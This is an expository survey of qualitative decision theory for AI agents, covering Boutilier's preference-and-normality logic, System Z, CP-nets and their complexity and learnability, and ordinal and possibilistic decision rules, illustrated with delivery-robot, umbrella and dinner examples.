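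Tan and Pearl (1994), in *Qualitative Decision Theory*, let users state how strongly they desire something under a given condition. According to Boutilier, they argue that when the user has expressed no view, worlds should default towards indifference instead of towards the top of the ranking. Boutilier replies that a plain ranking has no neutral point, since each world is only better than, worse than or level with another. He also argues that demoting worlds without a reason gives the agent goals that nobody set. If the agent ranked one of the three places for the equipment below the others, it would have to avoid that place to reach a best world, whereas if all three tie, it can use whichever is convenient.

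That is a good argument against demoting worlds arbitrarily, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to whatever they leave out. If the third place is in front of the fire exit, the user would object, but may never have thought to mention it. System Z can put a world the user has asked for and one the user has never considered together at the top, and a neutral point would at least let the agent distinguish between them.

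### When one of two preferences fails

System Z has a defect that affects even the delivery robot from Boutilier's introduction. Suppose the user tells the robot that ideally part A arrives and ideally part B arrives. A world with both parts violates neither statement, so both statements get priority 0, and every world that violates one or both of them is ranked at the same level. If B is missing, delivering A alone therefore ranks the same as delivering nothing, and the robot has no reason to deliver A. Traditional goals have the same problem, which the ranking was meant to fix.

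Boutilier acknowledges that once the user's preference for B has failed, System Z no longer supports the preference for A. He mentions "rule counting" systems as a possible remedy. If the robot counts violations, it brings A, because delivering A alone violates one statement and delivering nothing violates two. But a simple count treats all violations of the same priority as equally serious. A robot asked for an engine and two spare screws, and unable to carry everything, would leave the engine behind rather than both screws, because that counts as one violation instead of two.

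The user can also repair the ranking by adding "if B is missing, ideally A still arrives". This remark gets priority 1 and moves the empty delivery down to a third level. However, the user has to foresee that B might be missing.

*A Preference-Based Approach to Default Reasoning* describes another way to derive a ranking of worlds from conditional statements. The statement "birds fly" ranks worlds in which birds fly above worlds in which they don't, all other things being equal. Read the same way, "ideally A arrives" ranks the world in which only A arrives above the world in which nothing does, because the two differ only in whether A arrives. In *Everything Else Being Equal*, Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008) distinguish this reading from "all other things being normal", the reading Boutilier intends for his conditionals.

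### Adding what normally happens

An agent that consults only the preference ranking will leave the umbrella at home on a cloudy morning, because the best cloudy worlds are dry ones without an umbrella. It also needs to know that clouds usually bring rain. Boutilier's fuller logic, QDT (for qualitative decision theory), therefore adds a normality ordering, which ranks the same worlds by how expected they are. The rule *A* ⇒ *B*, "normally *B* if *A*", holds when *B* is true in all the most normal worlds where *A* is true. This has the same form as the definition of a conditional preference, so System Z can complete the normality ordering as well. The user can say that it usually rains when it is cloudy without giving a probability.

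The agent adds its expectations to the known facts before it looks at preferences. On the cloudy morning it adds the expectation of rain, and in the best worlds with clouds and rain the user has an umbrella. If the agent learns that the weather will stay dry despite the clouds, it drops that expectation and leaves the umbrella at home.

The agent can't change whether it rains, but it can change many other facts, and Boutilier's office example shows how it should treat them. A robot has to prepare an office before its user arrives. It can bring coffee or tea and set the thermostat high or low. The user prefers tea and a high thermostat when it rains, and coffee and a low thermostat when it doesn't. At the start, it is overcast, the thermostat is low and there are no drinks. The robot has a rule that it normally rains when it is overcast.

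1. **Add the expectations.** The known facts are that it is overcast, the thermostat is low, and there is neither coffee nor tea. The rule adds rain.
2. **Set aside what the robot can control.** This removes the thermostat and the drinks, and leaves overcast and rain.
3. **Find the best worlds in which the remaining facts hold.** In all of them the user has tea and the thermostat is high.
4. **Act on the controllable part.** The robot brings tea and turns the thermostat up.

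Without step 2, the robot would never change anything. If it looked for the best worlds in which the thermostat is low, the thermostat would be low in all of them, and the robot would conclude that the user wants it low.

The robot also can't set the controllable facts aside before step 1, because they may be evidence about things it can't control. In a variant of the example, the robot doesn't expect rain from overcast skies alone, but it does if the thermostat is also set high, because the user turns it up the night before if rain seems likely. The robot has to use the thermostat setting to predict the weather before treating the setting as something it can change. Boutilier adds that the setting is only evidence of rain, since turning up the thermostat doesn't make rain more likely.

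This decision requires the user to supply only one rule about the weather and two preferences for rainy days. System Z supplies the other assumption it depends on, that an overcast sky doesn't change what the user wants in the rain. The robot may bring coffee as well as tea, because the user has not objected to having both. A user who does object can add a preference for exactly one drink.

Boutilier gives the robot a more detailed ranking than this decision requires, with four levels and the right drink ahead of the right temperature. The user's four basic preferences (a drink and a thermostat setting for each kind of weather) produce only two levels under System Z, so if there were no tea on a rainy day, the robot would rank a warm office no higher than a cold one. Two more remarks for each kind of weather give the full ranking. For rain, they are "if I can't have both, ideally I have the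 tea" and "if there is no tea, ideally the heating is still high". The total of eight remarks is still small, but half of them require the user to anticipate failures.

The agent treats whatever it expects as certain, so it never weighs the chance of being wrong against the harm that would follow. If it expects to cross a freeway safely, it will run across to save five minutes. Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, gives a decision-theoretic account of statements such as "You ought to do A, if C". Boutilier describes it as allowing expected-utility calculations with rough orders of magnitude. This gives stronger conclusions but requires more information from the user.

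### Deciding when the facts are unknown

Sometimes the agent has no expectation either way. Suppose it knows nothing about the weather and has the following ranking, which Boutilier uses in the umbrella example and which is slightly finer than the one from System Z:

1. dry, no umbrella
2. rain, umbrella
3. dry, umbrella
4. rain, no umbrella

The agent can compare its two options by their best and worst possible results.

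| Option | Best possible result | Worst possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2nd (rain) | 3rd (dry) |
| Leave it at home | 1st (dry) | 4th (rain) |

An optimistic agent using the maximax rule compares the options by their best outcomes and leaves the umbrella at home. A cautious agent using maximin compares them by their worst outcomes and takes the umbrella. Both rules require only a ranking of the outcomes. Boutilier sets aside minimax regret, which picks the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best option is smallest, because it requires the sizes of the shortfalls.

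Optimism makes sense if a cooperative partner decides the unknown facts, and caution if an adversary does, but some facts, such as the weather, are decided by neither. Boutilier suggests that even a cautious agent should look beyond the worst case. When several options have equally good worst results, it can choose the one with the best possible result, since the worst may not happen.

The optimistic choice is also easier to compute than the cautious one. With ten yes/no actions, the agent can settle them one at a time, checking at each step whether a best world is still achievable, which takes ten tests. The cautious choice has no such shortcut in general, and in the worst case the agent has to search all 1,024 combinations of actions.

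The agent might do better to find out more before it acts. In numerical decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from making an observation first. In Boutilier's qualitative version, an observation is worthwhile if at least one of its possible results would rule out an option that the agent now considers best. The cautious agent would take the umbrella, but would leave it at home if it phoned the weather office and learned that rain was impossible, so the call is worthwhile. The call is also worthwhile for the optimistic agent, which would change its plan only if it learned that it was going to rain.

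Two observations can be worth making together when neither is worth making alone. Suppose the delivery robot can get part B only if B is in the storeroom and the storeroom is unlocked. A cautious robot fetches the substitutes. Checking the inventory alone won't change that, since the door may be locked, and checking the door alone won't either, since B may be elsewhere. But if the robot checks both and finds that B is there and the door is unlocked, it can safely go for B. The robot must therefore consider combinations of observations, and the number of combinations doubles with each new thing it could observe.

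This test shows only whether an observation could change the decision, not how probable the change is or how much time or other resources the observation would take. A ten-minute walk to the storeroom passes the test even if the robot has almost no chance of finding B there.

### What people mean by "I prefer"

An agent can also go wrong when it translates a remark into the logic. Suppose a user says, "I want my umbrella if it's raining", and adds that they don't want it if they drive to work in the rain. The direct translations are *I*(umbrella|rain) and *I*(no umbrella|rain and driving). If the user drove in any of the best rainy worlds, the first statement would require an umbrella there and the second would forbid it. So the user walks in all of those worlds, and the agent concludes that they would rather walk to work in the rain than drive.

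Most people who say these two things would probably rather drive. Boutilier explains that the first remark may express an expected preference, which assumes what normally accompanies the stated condition. The user can't usually get a lift, so "if it's raining" means "if it's raining and I'm walking, as usual". In QDT, the agent can represent this by conditioning on rain together with the uncontrollable facts it expects when it rains. If the user also says that they prefer to drive in the rain, the agent can infer that they normally can't. Under the direct translation, the three remarks contradict one another.

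A third kind of preference takes priority over everything else. If deliveries to a certain customer must be on time, then every world in which they are on time ranks above every world in which they are not. People may use "I want" for all three kinds, and anyone using the logic must decide which kind a speaker means.

Boutilier proves that QDT is sound and complete, meaning that its rules derive all and only the statements that are true in every pair of orderings it allows. The proof guarantees that the deductions are valid, but not that the agent has translated the user's remarks correctly or that the user is indifferent to everything they left out. Boutilier did not test either assumption on people. An agent could check some of its conclusions by asking, for instance, whether the user really would rather walk in the rain. The user would then have to be available for questions again, though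 perhaps for only a few.

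## Preferences that hold other things being equal

If a user tells a robot that ideally they would have part A, and that ideally they would have part B, then under System Z the robot has no reason to deliver A once B is missing. The ceteris paribus reading (Latin for "other things being equal") avoids this mistake, because each remark compares only worlds that are identical except for the feature it names. Van Benthem and colleagues trace this reading to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in the early 1960s.

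### Goals as comparisons between matching worlds

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, used this reading to define the goals of AI planning in terms of preferences. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. On their definition, having bananas is a goal if an outcome with bananas is always at least as good as an otherwise identical outcome without them. Some outcomes with bananas can still be worse than some without them, since the monkey might get the bananas late or slip on a peel along the way. An action that achieves the goal can make the monkey worse off, because the action may change other things too.

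Boutilier's *I*(tea|rain) concerns only the best rainy worlds. The ceteris paribus version covers every pair of rainy worlds that differ only in the drink, so it also applies when the office is cold and the user is late. Under this assumption, one remark settled 256 pairs of worlds in the earlier count.

Because a ceteris paribus preference covers more cases, users have to state its exceptions. In Boutilier's logic, a user can say that they would ideally have no umbrella, and that they would ideally have one if it rains. These remarks contradict each other when read ceteris paribus, because the first also applies to two rainy worlds that differ only in the umbrella. The user has to limit the first remark to dry weather. The agent then can't deduce that the user prefers dry weather, because neither remark compares a dry world with a rainy one. Boutilier's logic does allow that deduction from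 the original remarks.

The list of attributes determines which worlds match. Wellman and Doyle describe someone who wants a raincoat on when out in the rain and off otherwise. If the attributes are "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain", wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because the person prefers it only in the rain. Suppose instead that the list replaces "out in the rain" with two attributes, "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain" and "no raincoat and not in the rain". Putting on the raincoat when not in the rain then changes these attributes too, so other things are not equal. Only rainy worlds still match, and wearing a raincoat becomes a goal, although the person's preferences have not changed.

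Wellman and Doyle suggest replacing such a goal with a more fundamental one, such as staying dry, or attaching a condition to it.

### CP-nets

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) builds a general representation out of conditional statements of this kind. A CP-net (conditional preference network) is a diagram with one node per attribute. For each attribute, the user names the other attributes that affect which of its values the user prefers. These are its parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the attribute. The user then fills in a table that ranks the attribute's values for every combination of the parents' values.

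Suppose the table for attribute *X* ranks the value *x* above *x*′ when the parents have the values *u*. Under the ceteris paribus reading, this means

$$(u, x, y) \succ (u, x', y) \quad \text{for every assignment } y \text{ of values to the remaining attributes,}$$

where ≻ stands for "is better than". The diagram resembles a Bayesian network, but its arrows represent what preferences depend on, rather than what probabilities depend on.

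One of the paper's examples is a dinner with three attributes. The diner prefers meat to fish as a main course, does not want two fish courses, and wants a wine that suits the soup.

| Attribute | Parent | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | meat over fish |
| Soup | main course | with meat, fish soup over vegetable; with fish, vegetable soup over fish |
| Wine | soup | with fish soup, white over red; with vegetable soup, red over white |

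An improving flip changes one attribute to a value that its table ranks higher, and leaves everything else alone. In a net without loops, one outcome is better than another exactly when a series of improving flips leads from the worse to the better. The worst dinner here is fish with fish soup and red wine, and six flips turn it into the best:

1. Change the wine to white, which suits fish soup.
2. Change the soup to vegetable, because the main course is fish.
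3. Change the wine back to red, which suits vegetable soup.
4. Change the main course to meat.
5. Change the soup to fish, because the main course is now meat.
6. Change the wine to white again.

This series passes through seven of the eight possible dinners, so the net ranks all seven. The remaining dinner is meat with vegetable soup and white wine. It is worse than the same meal with red wine and better than fish with vegetable soup and white wine, but no series of flips connects it in either direction with fish, vegetable soup and red wine. The meat dinner has the better main course but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for the soup, while the fish dinner's only fault is its main course. The five statements do not determine whether a failure on the main course is worse than failures on both the soup and the wine, so the net leaves these two dinners incomparable and ranks the other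 27 pairs.

Five statements settle so much partly because, as Boutilier and colleagues point out, the ceteris paribus reading makes a parent's preferences more important than its child's. Suppose a diner always prefers meat to fish, and thinks vegetable soup is right with fish but wrong with meat. The diner must still prefer meat with vegetable soup to fish with vegetable soup, since the two dinners differ only in the main course. The diner never has to say that the main course matters more than the soup, because that follows from stating the preference for meat unconditionally and making the soup preference depend on the main course.

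### Few statements and many gaps

An attribute with *k* yes/no parents has a table with 2^*k* rows. If each of *n* yes/no attributes has at most *k* parents, the user makes at most *n* × 2^*k* statements. For ten attributes with up to two parents each, that is at most 40 statements, compared with 1,024 possible outcomes. If the arrows form no loops, the maximum falls to 35, by the same count used earlier for Bayesian networks.

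Much of this saving comes from independence. Among the 1,024 outcomes, 5,120 pairs differ in exactly one attribute, and the 40 statements cover them all because most attributes do not affect preferences over most others. If the preference over each attribute depended on all nine others, the tables would have 10 × 2^9 = 5,120 rows, one for each pair, so nothing would be saved.

The rest of the reduction in effort comes from leaving many pairs of outcomes incomparable. Suppose that ten attributes have no arrows between them, so that ten statements fill in the whole net. One outcome is then better than another only if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. There are 3^10 − 2^10 = 58,025 such pairs out of 523,776, so the net leaves 89 percent of pairs unranked. An additive utility function for the same ten attributes takes nine standard gambles and compares every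 pair.

These gaps matter when the delivery robot can't satisfy every preference. If it can carry either A or B but not both, and the net has no arrow between them, it has no reason to choose one over the other. Likewise, a robot that can bring either an engine or two spare screws can't conclude that either is better, whereas counting violations would favor the screws. In both cases, the robot has to ask the user, pick arbitrarily, or follow some further rule.

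Wellman and Doyle had already found this limitation in plain goals. Given only a set of goals, one outcome ranks above another only if it meets all the goals that the other meets and the two are otherwise alike. They concluded that an agent needs more than goals to choose well, and suggested also specifying how strongly the user prefers one competing goal to another.

### Finding the best outcome

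If the arrows form no loops, the agent can find the best outcome in one pass. It starts with the attributes that have no parents, gives each its preferred value, and follows the arrows, using the values already chosen to look up the right row of each table. For the dinner, this gives meat, then fish soup, then white wine. The same pass works when some values are already fixed. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the agent sets the main course to fish and chooses vegetable soup and red wine.

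Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that uses this method to display medical records. In their example, a physician fills in the tables for six items, including a CT scan, two X-rays and some notes. The physician prefers to hide the CT scan and, when it is hidden, to show a segmented version of the recent X-ray. If a reader zooms in on the top right of the scan, the program fixes that choice and runs through the net again. It then shows the X-ray without the segments and adds a summary of the notes. The physician doesn't have to foresee every combination of readers' choices.

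The one-pass method is not enough when the agent must choose from a given list of outcomes, such as the flights on sale today, because the ideal combination may not be on it. The agent can still order the list so that no flight ranks below one that the net shows is worse. For *m* outcomes and *n* attributes, this takes time proportional to *nm*² at most. But one flight may rank above another only because the net doesn't rule out that order, so a higher rank doesn't show that the user prefers that flight.

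### Comparing two outcomes

To show that one outcome is better than another, the agent has to find a series of improving flips from the worse to the better, and it can easily choose a flip that leads to a dead end. In another of the paper's examples, someone prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers, and prefers a red shirt if the two match and a white shirt if they don't. Suppose the agent has to determine whether a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt are better than a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. Starting from the second outfit, it could improve the trousers by changing them to black, but then no improving flip could turn them white again. It has to change the jacket first, which makes the white shirt the better choice, and then change the shirt.

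If each yes/no attribute has at most one parent and the arrows form no loops, an algorithm can avoid dead ends and make the comparison in time proportional to *n*². Boutilier and colleagues prove that the comparison is NP-complete for some slightly more complicated nets, in which at most one path of arrows leads from any attribute to any other. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

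*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) settled the general case, in which arrows may form loops. It proves that comparing two outcomes is PSPACE-complete, even with yes/no attributes. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. The proof turns planning problems into CP-nets. A planner looks for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and each action has conditions and effects. The proof breaks every action into steps that change one attribute each, and writes each step as a conditional preference. A plan then exists exactly when a series of improving flips leads from the start to the goal. So an agent that had such preferences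 instead of goals could face a search as hard as planning just to compare two outcomes.

This result describes how the difficulty grows in the worst case. With ten yes/no attributes, a computer can list all 1,024 outcomes and 5,120 possible flips and follow the arrows. With fifty attributes there are about 10^15 outcomes, so the agent has to use methods that exploit the structure of the particular net.

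Some ordinary preferences can only be represented by nets with loops. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white. Each attribute depends on the other, and no loop-free net gives the same preferences. The four-level umbrella ranking that Boutilier used in 1994 has the same pattern. It places a dry day above a rainy one if the user has no umbrella, but a rainy day above a dry one if the user has an umbrella, presumably because the user hates carrying it for nothing.

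Loops can also make a net inconsistent. Suppose the diner prefers white wine with fish and red wine with meat, but would rather eat meat if the wine is white and fish if it is red. Starting from fish and white wine, the diner would improve the meal by changing to meat, then to red wine, then back to fish, and then back to white wine, so fish with white wine would be better than itself. A net without loops is always consistent, but checking whether a net with loops is consistent is also PSPACE-complete. Boutilier and colleagues exclude loops, and found it difficult to think of natural examples of them. They suggest merging attributes that depend on each other into one, so the diner would make a single choice among four pairings of food and wine.

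### Learning a net from a user

A user may not be able to say which attributes affect which preferences. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) studies how an agent could find out using two kinds of query. In an equivalence query, the agent proposes an entire net, and the user either accepts it or gives a pair of outcomes that the net gets wrong. In a membership query, the agent asks whether the user prefers one outcome to another.

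Few people could check an entire net, but the agent can treat their behaviour as the answer. Koriche and Zanuttini imagine a household robot that lays out evening clothes for Susan. If she doesn't like the outfit, she changes one item, and the robot treats this as a correction. Her preferences are the same as in the jacket, trousers and shirt example, but the robot also has to consider coats, hats and shoes, which turn out not to matter.

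Susan once swapped a white shirt for a red one when she was wearing a black jacket and black trousers. On a later evening the black trousers are in the wash, so the robot lays out a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and she changes the shirt to white. Some other item must have reversed her preference, and the robot finds it by binary search. It asks whether she would prefer the red shirt with the coat, hat and jacket from the first evening and the trousers and shoes from the second. She says no, so the cause is not among the first three items. The robot then changes the trousers to the first evening's pair and asks again. She says yes, so her choice of shirt depends on the trousers.

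For a loop-free net with *r* table rows and *e* arrows, Koriche and Zanuttini prove that this method needs at most *r* + *e* + 1 equivalence queries and *e* × ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ membership queries, where *n* is the number of attributes and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Susan's net has six rows and two arrows, so with six attributes the robot needs at most eight corrections and six questions. A net with ten attributes and up to two parents each has at most 35 rows and 17 arrows, so it needs at most 52 corrections and 68 questions. Completely ranking the 1,024 outcomes takes at least 8,770 comparisons. The number of questions grows slowly as irrelevant attributes are added. If the same net were hidden among 1,000 attributes, the maximum would rise from 68 questions to 170. Koriche and Zanuttini also prove a lower bound fairly close to these numbers, so no method could do much better in general.

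The questions are also easier than most comparisons, because the two outcomes differ in only one attribute. But the robot does have to ask them, because Koriche and Zanuttini prove that corrections alone are not enough to learn loop-free nets efficiently. In the proof, the preference about one attribute reverses only when roughly log₂ *n* particular others all have certain values. A user can then answer every wrong proposal with a correction that rules out only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

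These guarantees assume that the user's answers fit some loop-free net exactly, but real users may contradict themselves. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* describes an algorithm that tolerates some contradictions and reports tests of it on synthetic and real datasets.

### What users mean by such statements

The argument for CP-nets depends on people being able to make ceteris paribus statements correctly. Boutilier and colleagues call such statements "arguably quite natural" and quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who once told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant tables of about the same height, wood and price. They also cite the programs that display web pages and medical records, whose authors were able to write their preferences as loop-free nets. The paper reports no experiment that checks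 whether users' statements match their choices.

One of their own examples shows how an innocent remark can go wrong. Suppose a user does not mind whether their jacket is black or white, but wants their trousers to match it. Read ceteris paribus, the first remark means that a black jacket with white trousers is exactly as good as a white jacket with white trousers. It also means that a white jacket with black trousers is as good as a black jacket with black trousers. Together with the preference for matching, this gives a contradiction:

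- black jacket and black trousers are better than black jacket and white trousers,
- which are as good as white jacket and white trousers,
- which are better than white jacket and black trousers,
- which are as good as black jacket and black trousers.

The user presumably meant that they would be equally happy with either matching outfit. To say this in a CP-net, they would have to merge the jacket and trousers into one attribute or use a loop. The agent can detect this mistake because the statements conflict. If a user says "I prefer fish soup" while thinking only of dinners with white wine, the agent can't detect the mistake, because the statement is too broad but still consistent.

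### From statements to a utility function

Many programs that plan or search need a number for each outcome, even if the user has supplied only comparisons. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) shows how to compute these numbers in three steps when outcomes are described by yes/no attributes. The preference statements it handles can be more complex than the rows of a CP-net, since one statement can compare combinations of several attributes.

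1. Rewrite each statement as a pair of patterns, in which each attribute has a value or a mark meaning "anything, as long as it is the same on both sides".
2. Draw a graph with a node for every outcome and an arrow from the better to the worse outcome of each pair that fits a pattern.
3. Give each outcome a number based on its place in the graph, such as the length of the longest path that leads down from it.

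Under this rule, the worst dinner in the example gets 0, the best gets 6, and the two incomparable dinners each get 3. McGeachie and Doyle also offer a rule that counts all the outcomes below a given one. The best dinner then gets 7, while the incomparable dinners stay at 3. Both sets of numbers fit the diner's statements. Since the numbers represent only an order, an agent can use them to rank outcomes but not to calculate expected utilities.

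The choice of rule also determines where outcomes that no statement mentions are ranked, although the user's statements give no basis for putting them at either the top or the bottom. The path rule gives them the lowest value, 0. Another of McGeachie and Doyle's rules starts at the top value and subtracts the length of the longest path leading down to an outcome, so it ranks them with the best outcomes, as System Z does.

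All of these methods can take exponential time. McGeachie and Doyle give four statements about four attributes that rank all 16 outcomes in one chain, in the same order as the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111. Ten statements of this kind produce a chain of 1,024 outcomes, and measuring that chain means following all of it. A very simple utility function, which adds up attribute weights of 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, gives the same ranking, so the example doesn't show that every method must be slow. In a 2002 thesis, McGeachie reduces the work by assuming forms of independence between attributes, much as analysts do when they ask for numerical utilities.

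McGeachie later extended the approach to include numerical trade-off ratios, which let a user say, for instance, that one attribute matters ten times as much as another. These ratios can fill gaps that comparisons leave. If the engine matters ten times as much as either screw and utility is additive, the robot should bring the engine. But the user is then supplying numbers again, and ten attributes require nine ratios, as many as the standard gambles they replace.

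## What a ranking without numbers cannot decide

A CP-net ranks outcomes, so an agent can act on it directly only if the agent knows what each action will lead to. Boutilier's logic of preferences and normal expectations also covers uncertain results, because the agent fills in unknown facts with whatever normally holds. But the agent then treats those expectations as certain, which is why, in Boutilier's example, it runs across a freeway to save five minutes.

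### How often the expectations may be wrong

Boutilier also worked out when the method can be trusted. Suppose that everything the agent expects is true with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose too that worlds on the same level of the preference ranking have roughly the same utility, that neighbouring levels differ in utility by at least δ, and that the best and worst levels differ by *R*.

If the expectations hold, the action the agent chooses leads to a level with some utility *u*, and any action it rejects leads to a level at least δ lower. If the expectations fail, the chosen action might lead to the worst level and a rejected one to the best. So

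$$EU(\text{chosen}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,u + \varepsilon\,u_{\text{worst}}, \qquad EU(\text{rejected}) \le (1-\varepsilon)(u-\delta) + \varepsilon\,u_{\text{best}}.$$

Subtracting the first from the second shows that a rejected action can be better by at most ε*R* − (1 − ε)δ. The chosen action is therefore certain to be optimal if

$$\delta(1-\varepsilon) \ge \varepsilon R.$$

If expectations fail one time in a hundred, the whole range of utility may be at most 99 times the smallest gap. Many everyday decisions easily meet this condition. If the four levels of the umbrella ranking are evenly spaced, then *R* = 3δ, and the method is safe as long as the forecast of rain is wrong no more than a quarter of the time. The condition is stricter than necessary here, because taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility until the chance of a dry day passes one half.

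On the freeway, the smallest gap is the value of five minutes, and the range runs from arriving early to being hit by a car. If every five minutes of delay is equally bad, 99 gaps add up to eight and a quarter hours. So with a 1 percent risk, the guarantee covers only people who would rather be hit than arrive more than about eight hours late. With a risk of one in a million, the limit rises to about nine and a half years. Boutilier also proves that the method's choice is never worse than the best action by more than ε*R*, but that loss can still be large when *R* includes death.

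The probability 1 − ε applies to all the agent's expectations together. If the agent relies on ten independent expectations, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6 percent, and the range may then be only about nine gaps.

The agent can't check any of this, because the user has not supplied ε, δ or *R*. Boutilier argues in defence that people usually have the stakes in mind when they state what normally happens, and that few would tell a robot that one normally gets across a freeway safely. But an agent applies the same rule to decisions the user wasn't thinking of. For example, "the corridor is normally empty" is a good enough reason to hurry round the corner with a cup of tea, but not with a flask of acid.

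Boutilier writes that weighing the risk against the five minutes requires assuming that the scales of preference and normality are calibrated to each other, and nothing in the user's statements justifies this. The assumption, usually called commensurability, is that one can compare a degree of preference with a degree of likelihood, and so judge whether an outcome is bad enough to matter given how unlikely it is.

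### Choosing what will probably turn out better

Another rule uses the same two rankings without calibrating them against each other. In *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013) study this rule, which they think is the first that comes to mind. The agent compares two options in every possible situation and chooses the one that is more likely to do at least as well as the other. It needs to know only which results are better and which events are more likely.

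*Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013) gives a small example in which this rule produces a cycle of preferences. For the delivery robot, suppose that one of three vans came this morning, each equally likely, and that the contents of three storerooms depend on which van it was.

| Storeroom | First van | Second van | Third van |
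|---|---|---|---|
| North | A and B | C and D | nothing |
| East | C and D | nothing | A and B |
| South | nothing | A and B | C and D |

The user prefers A and B to C and D, and C and D to nothing. North does better than East if the first or second van came, which has a probability of two thirds, so the rule ranks North above East. It likewise ranks East above South and South above North, so whichever storeroom the robot picks, the rule ranks another one higher. But each storeroom offers the same one-third chance of each result, so their expected utilities are equal whatever numbers the user would give the results.

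The circle can also include a clearly worse option. Dubois and colleagues give an example with three options and six possible situations. If one reads the payoffs as utilities, the options average 8.9, 9.4 and −1.1. The rule ranks the third option above the first because the third does better with probability 5/9. Its advantage in those cases is mostly small, and the first does much better in the rest.

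These circles disappear if the agent replaces probabilities with a possibility ordering, in which an event is exactly as plausible as its most plausible situation. Dubois and colleagues prove that strict preferences are then transitive. Boutilier's normality ordering compares events in the same way. But small chances no longer add up in such an ordering. If part B is more likely to be in the storeroom than in any one of three other places, the ordering makes the storeroom more plausible than the three places combined. This is wrong if the probabilities are 40 percent for the storeroom and 20 percent for each other place, because the three places then total 60 percent.

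Fargier and Perny show that this problem is general. If an agent's preference between two options depends only on which does better in each situation, then under mild further conditions the agent must be using a version of the rule above. If strict preferences are also transitive and there are at least three levels of results, one group of situations dominates all the rest. The agent prefers an option that does better throughout this group, whatever happens elsewhere. If one option does better in some situations in the group and the other does better in others, the agent has no preference between them.

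The proof resembles Arrow's theorem about the limits of voting rules. It treats each situation as a voter with its own ranking of the options, and the dominant group of situations as an oligarchy. If the group contains only one situation, that situation is a dictator. If the agent has no idea which situation is likelier, the group contains all of them, so the agent prefers one option to another only if the first does at least as well in every situation.

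On the freeway, the only two situations that matter are "a car would hit me" and "no car would hit me". If the second is more plausible, it is the dictator and the agent runs. If the two are equally plausible, the agent is undecided. The agent prefers the crosswalk only if it thinks being hit is more plausible. The rule never uses the size of the loss, so these preferences are the same whether a collision means a bruised knee or death.

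Some agents might also need transitive indifference, and either a preference or a definite tie between every two options. Fargier and Perny prove that the situations must then form a strict order in which the first is more likely than all the others put together, so such an agent can't represent a fair coin.

The theorem doesn't cover Boutilier's own method, because that method doesn't compare options situation by situation. But Fargier and Perny point out that it also relies on a decisive set of situations, the most normal ones.

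They look for ways to weaken the conditions. Requiring only that preferences never form a circle doesn't help much, because some situation then has an absolute veto. Comparing each option with fixed levels of success is more promising. One option is at least as good as another if, for every level, it is at least as likely to reach that level. The three storerooms now tie, as they should. On the freeway, running is more likely to get the agent there early and the crosswalk is more likely to get it there at all, so the rule leaves the two unranked. This is better than recommending running, but the agent still has to cross. It could decide by using only one level, which Fargier and Perny describe as the decision maker's aspiration. The crosswalk wins if the aspiration is "arrive unhurt", but running wins if it is "arrive early". Someone has to choose the aspiration, and in doing so makes the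 judgement about risk that is missing from the two rankings.

### Putting preference and plausibility on one scale

Possibility theory offers decision rules that do compare preference with plausibility, while asking for less than full probabilities and utilities. Both kinds of degree go on one scale from 0 to 1, on which only the order matters. Write π(*s*) for the plausibility of situation *s* and *u*(*f*(*s*)) for how good the result of option *f* is in it. The cautious version of the rule gives each option the value

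$$v(f) = \min_{s}\,\max\{1-\pi(s),\ u(f(s))\}.$$

Under this rule, a bad result can lower an option's value no further than the implausibility of the situation, which is 1 minus its plausibility. Suppose arriving early is worth 1, arriving by the crosswalk 0.9 and being hit 0. If the plausibility of being hit is 0.3, running has a value of 0.7 and the agent takes the crosswalk. If the plausibility is 0.05, running has a value of 0.95 and the agent runs. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether the implausibility of being hit is higher or lower than the value of taking the crosswalk.

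The user therefore has to say how the two rankings fit together. Fargier and Perny show this with four results and two situations, one more plausible than the other. One option gives the best result in the more plausible situation and the worst in the other, and its rival gives the two middle results. If the four results are placed at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the less plausible situation has plausibility 0.5, the first option wins by 0.4 to 0.3. If the results are instead placed at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which leaves both rankings unchanged, the rival wins by 0.7 to 0.6.

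Merging a ranking of four levels of preference and a ranking of four levels of plausibility into one takes at most seven comparisons. But the comparisons are strange, and few people could say whether a collision is more implausible than a short delay is acceptable, except by imagining the road and deciding whether they would run.

Even with a common scale, these rules can fail to favour a plan that is obviously better. Suppose the robot's lift may or may not be working, and both possibilities are fully plausible. One plan delivers A and B if the lift works, another delivers C and D, and both deliver nothing if it doesn't. The first plan is never worse and sometimes better, but the cautious rule gives both the value of delivering nothing. Fargier and Sabbadin, in *Qualitative decision under uncertainty* (2005), report that possibilistic rules generally have this defect, as do rules that calculate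 expected utility in rough orders of magnitude. Those calculations can ignore a saving of five minutes when there is a risk of a much larger loss, even if both plans carry the same risk.

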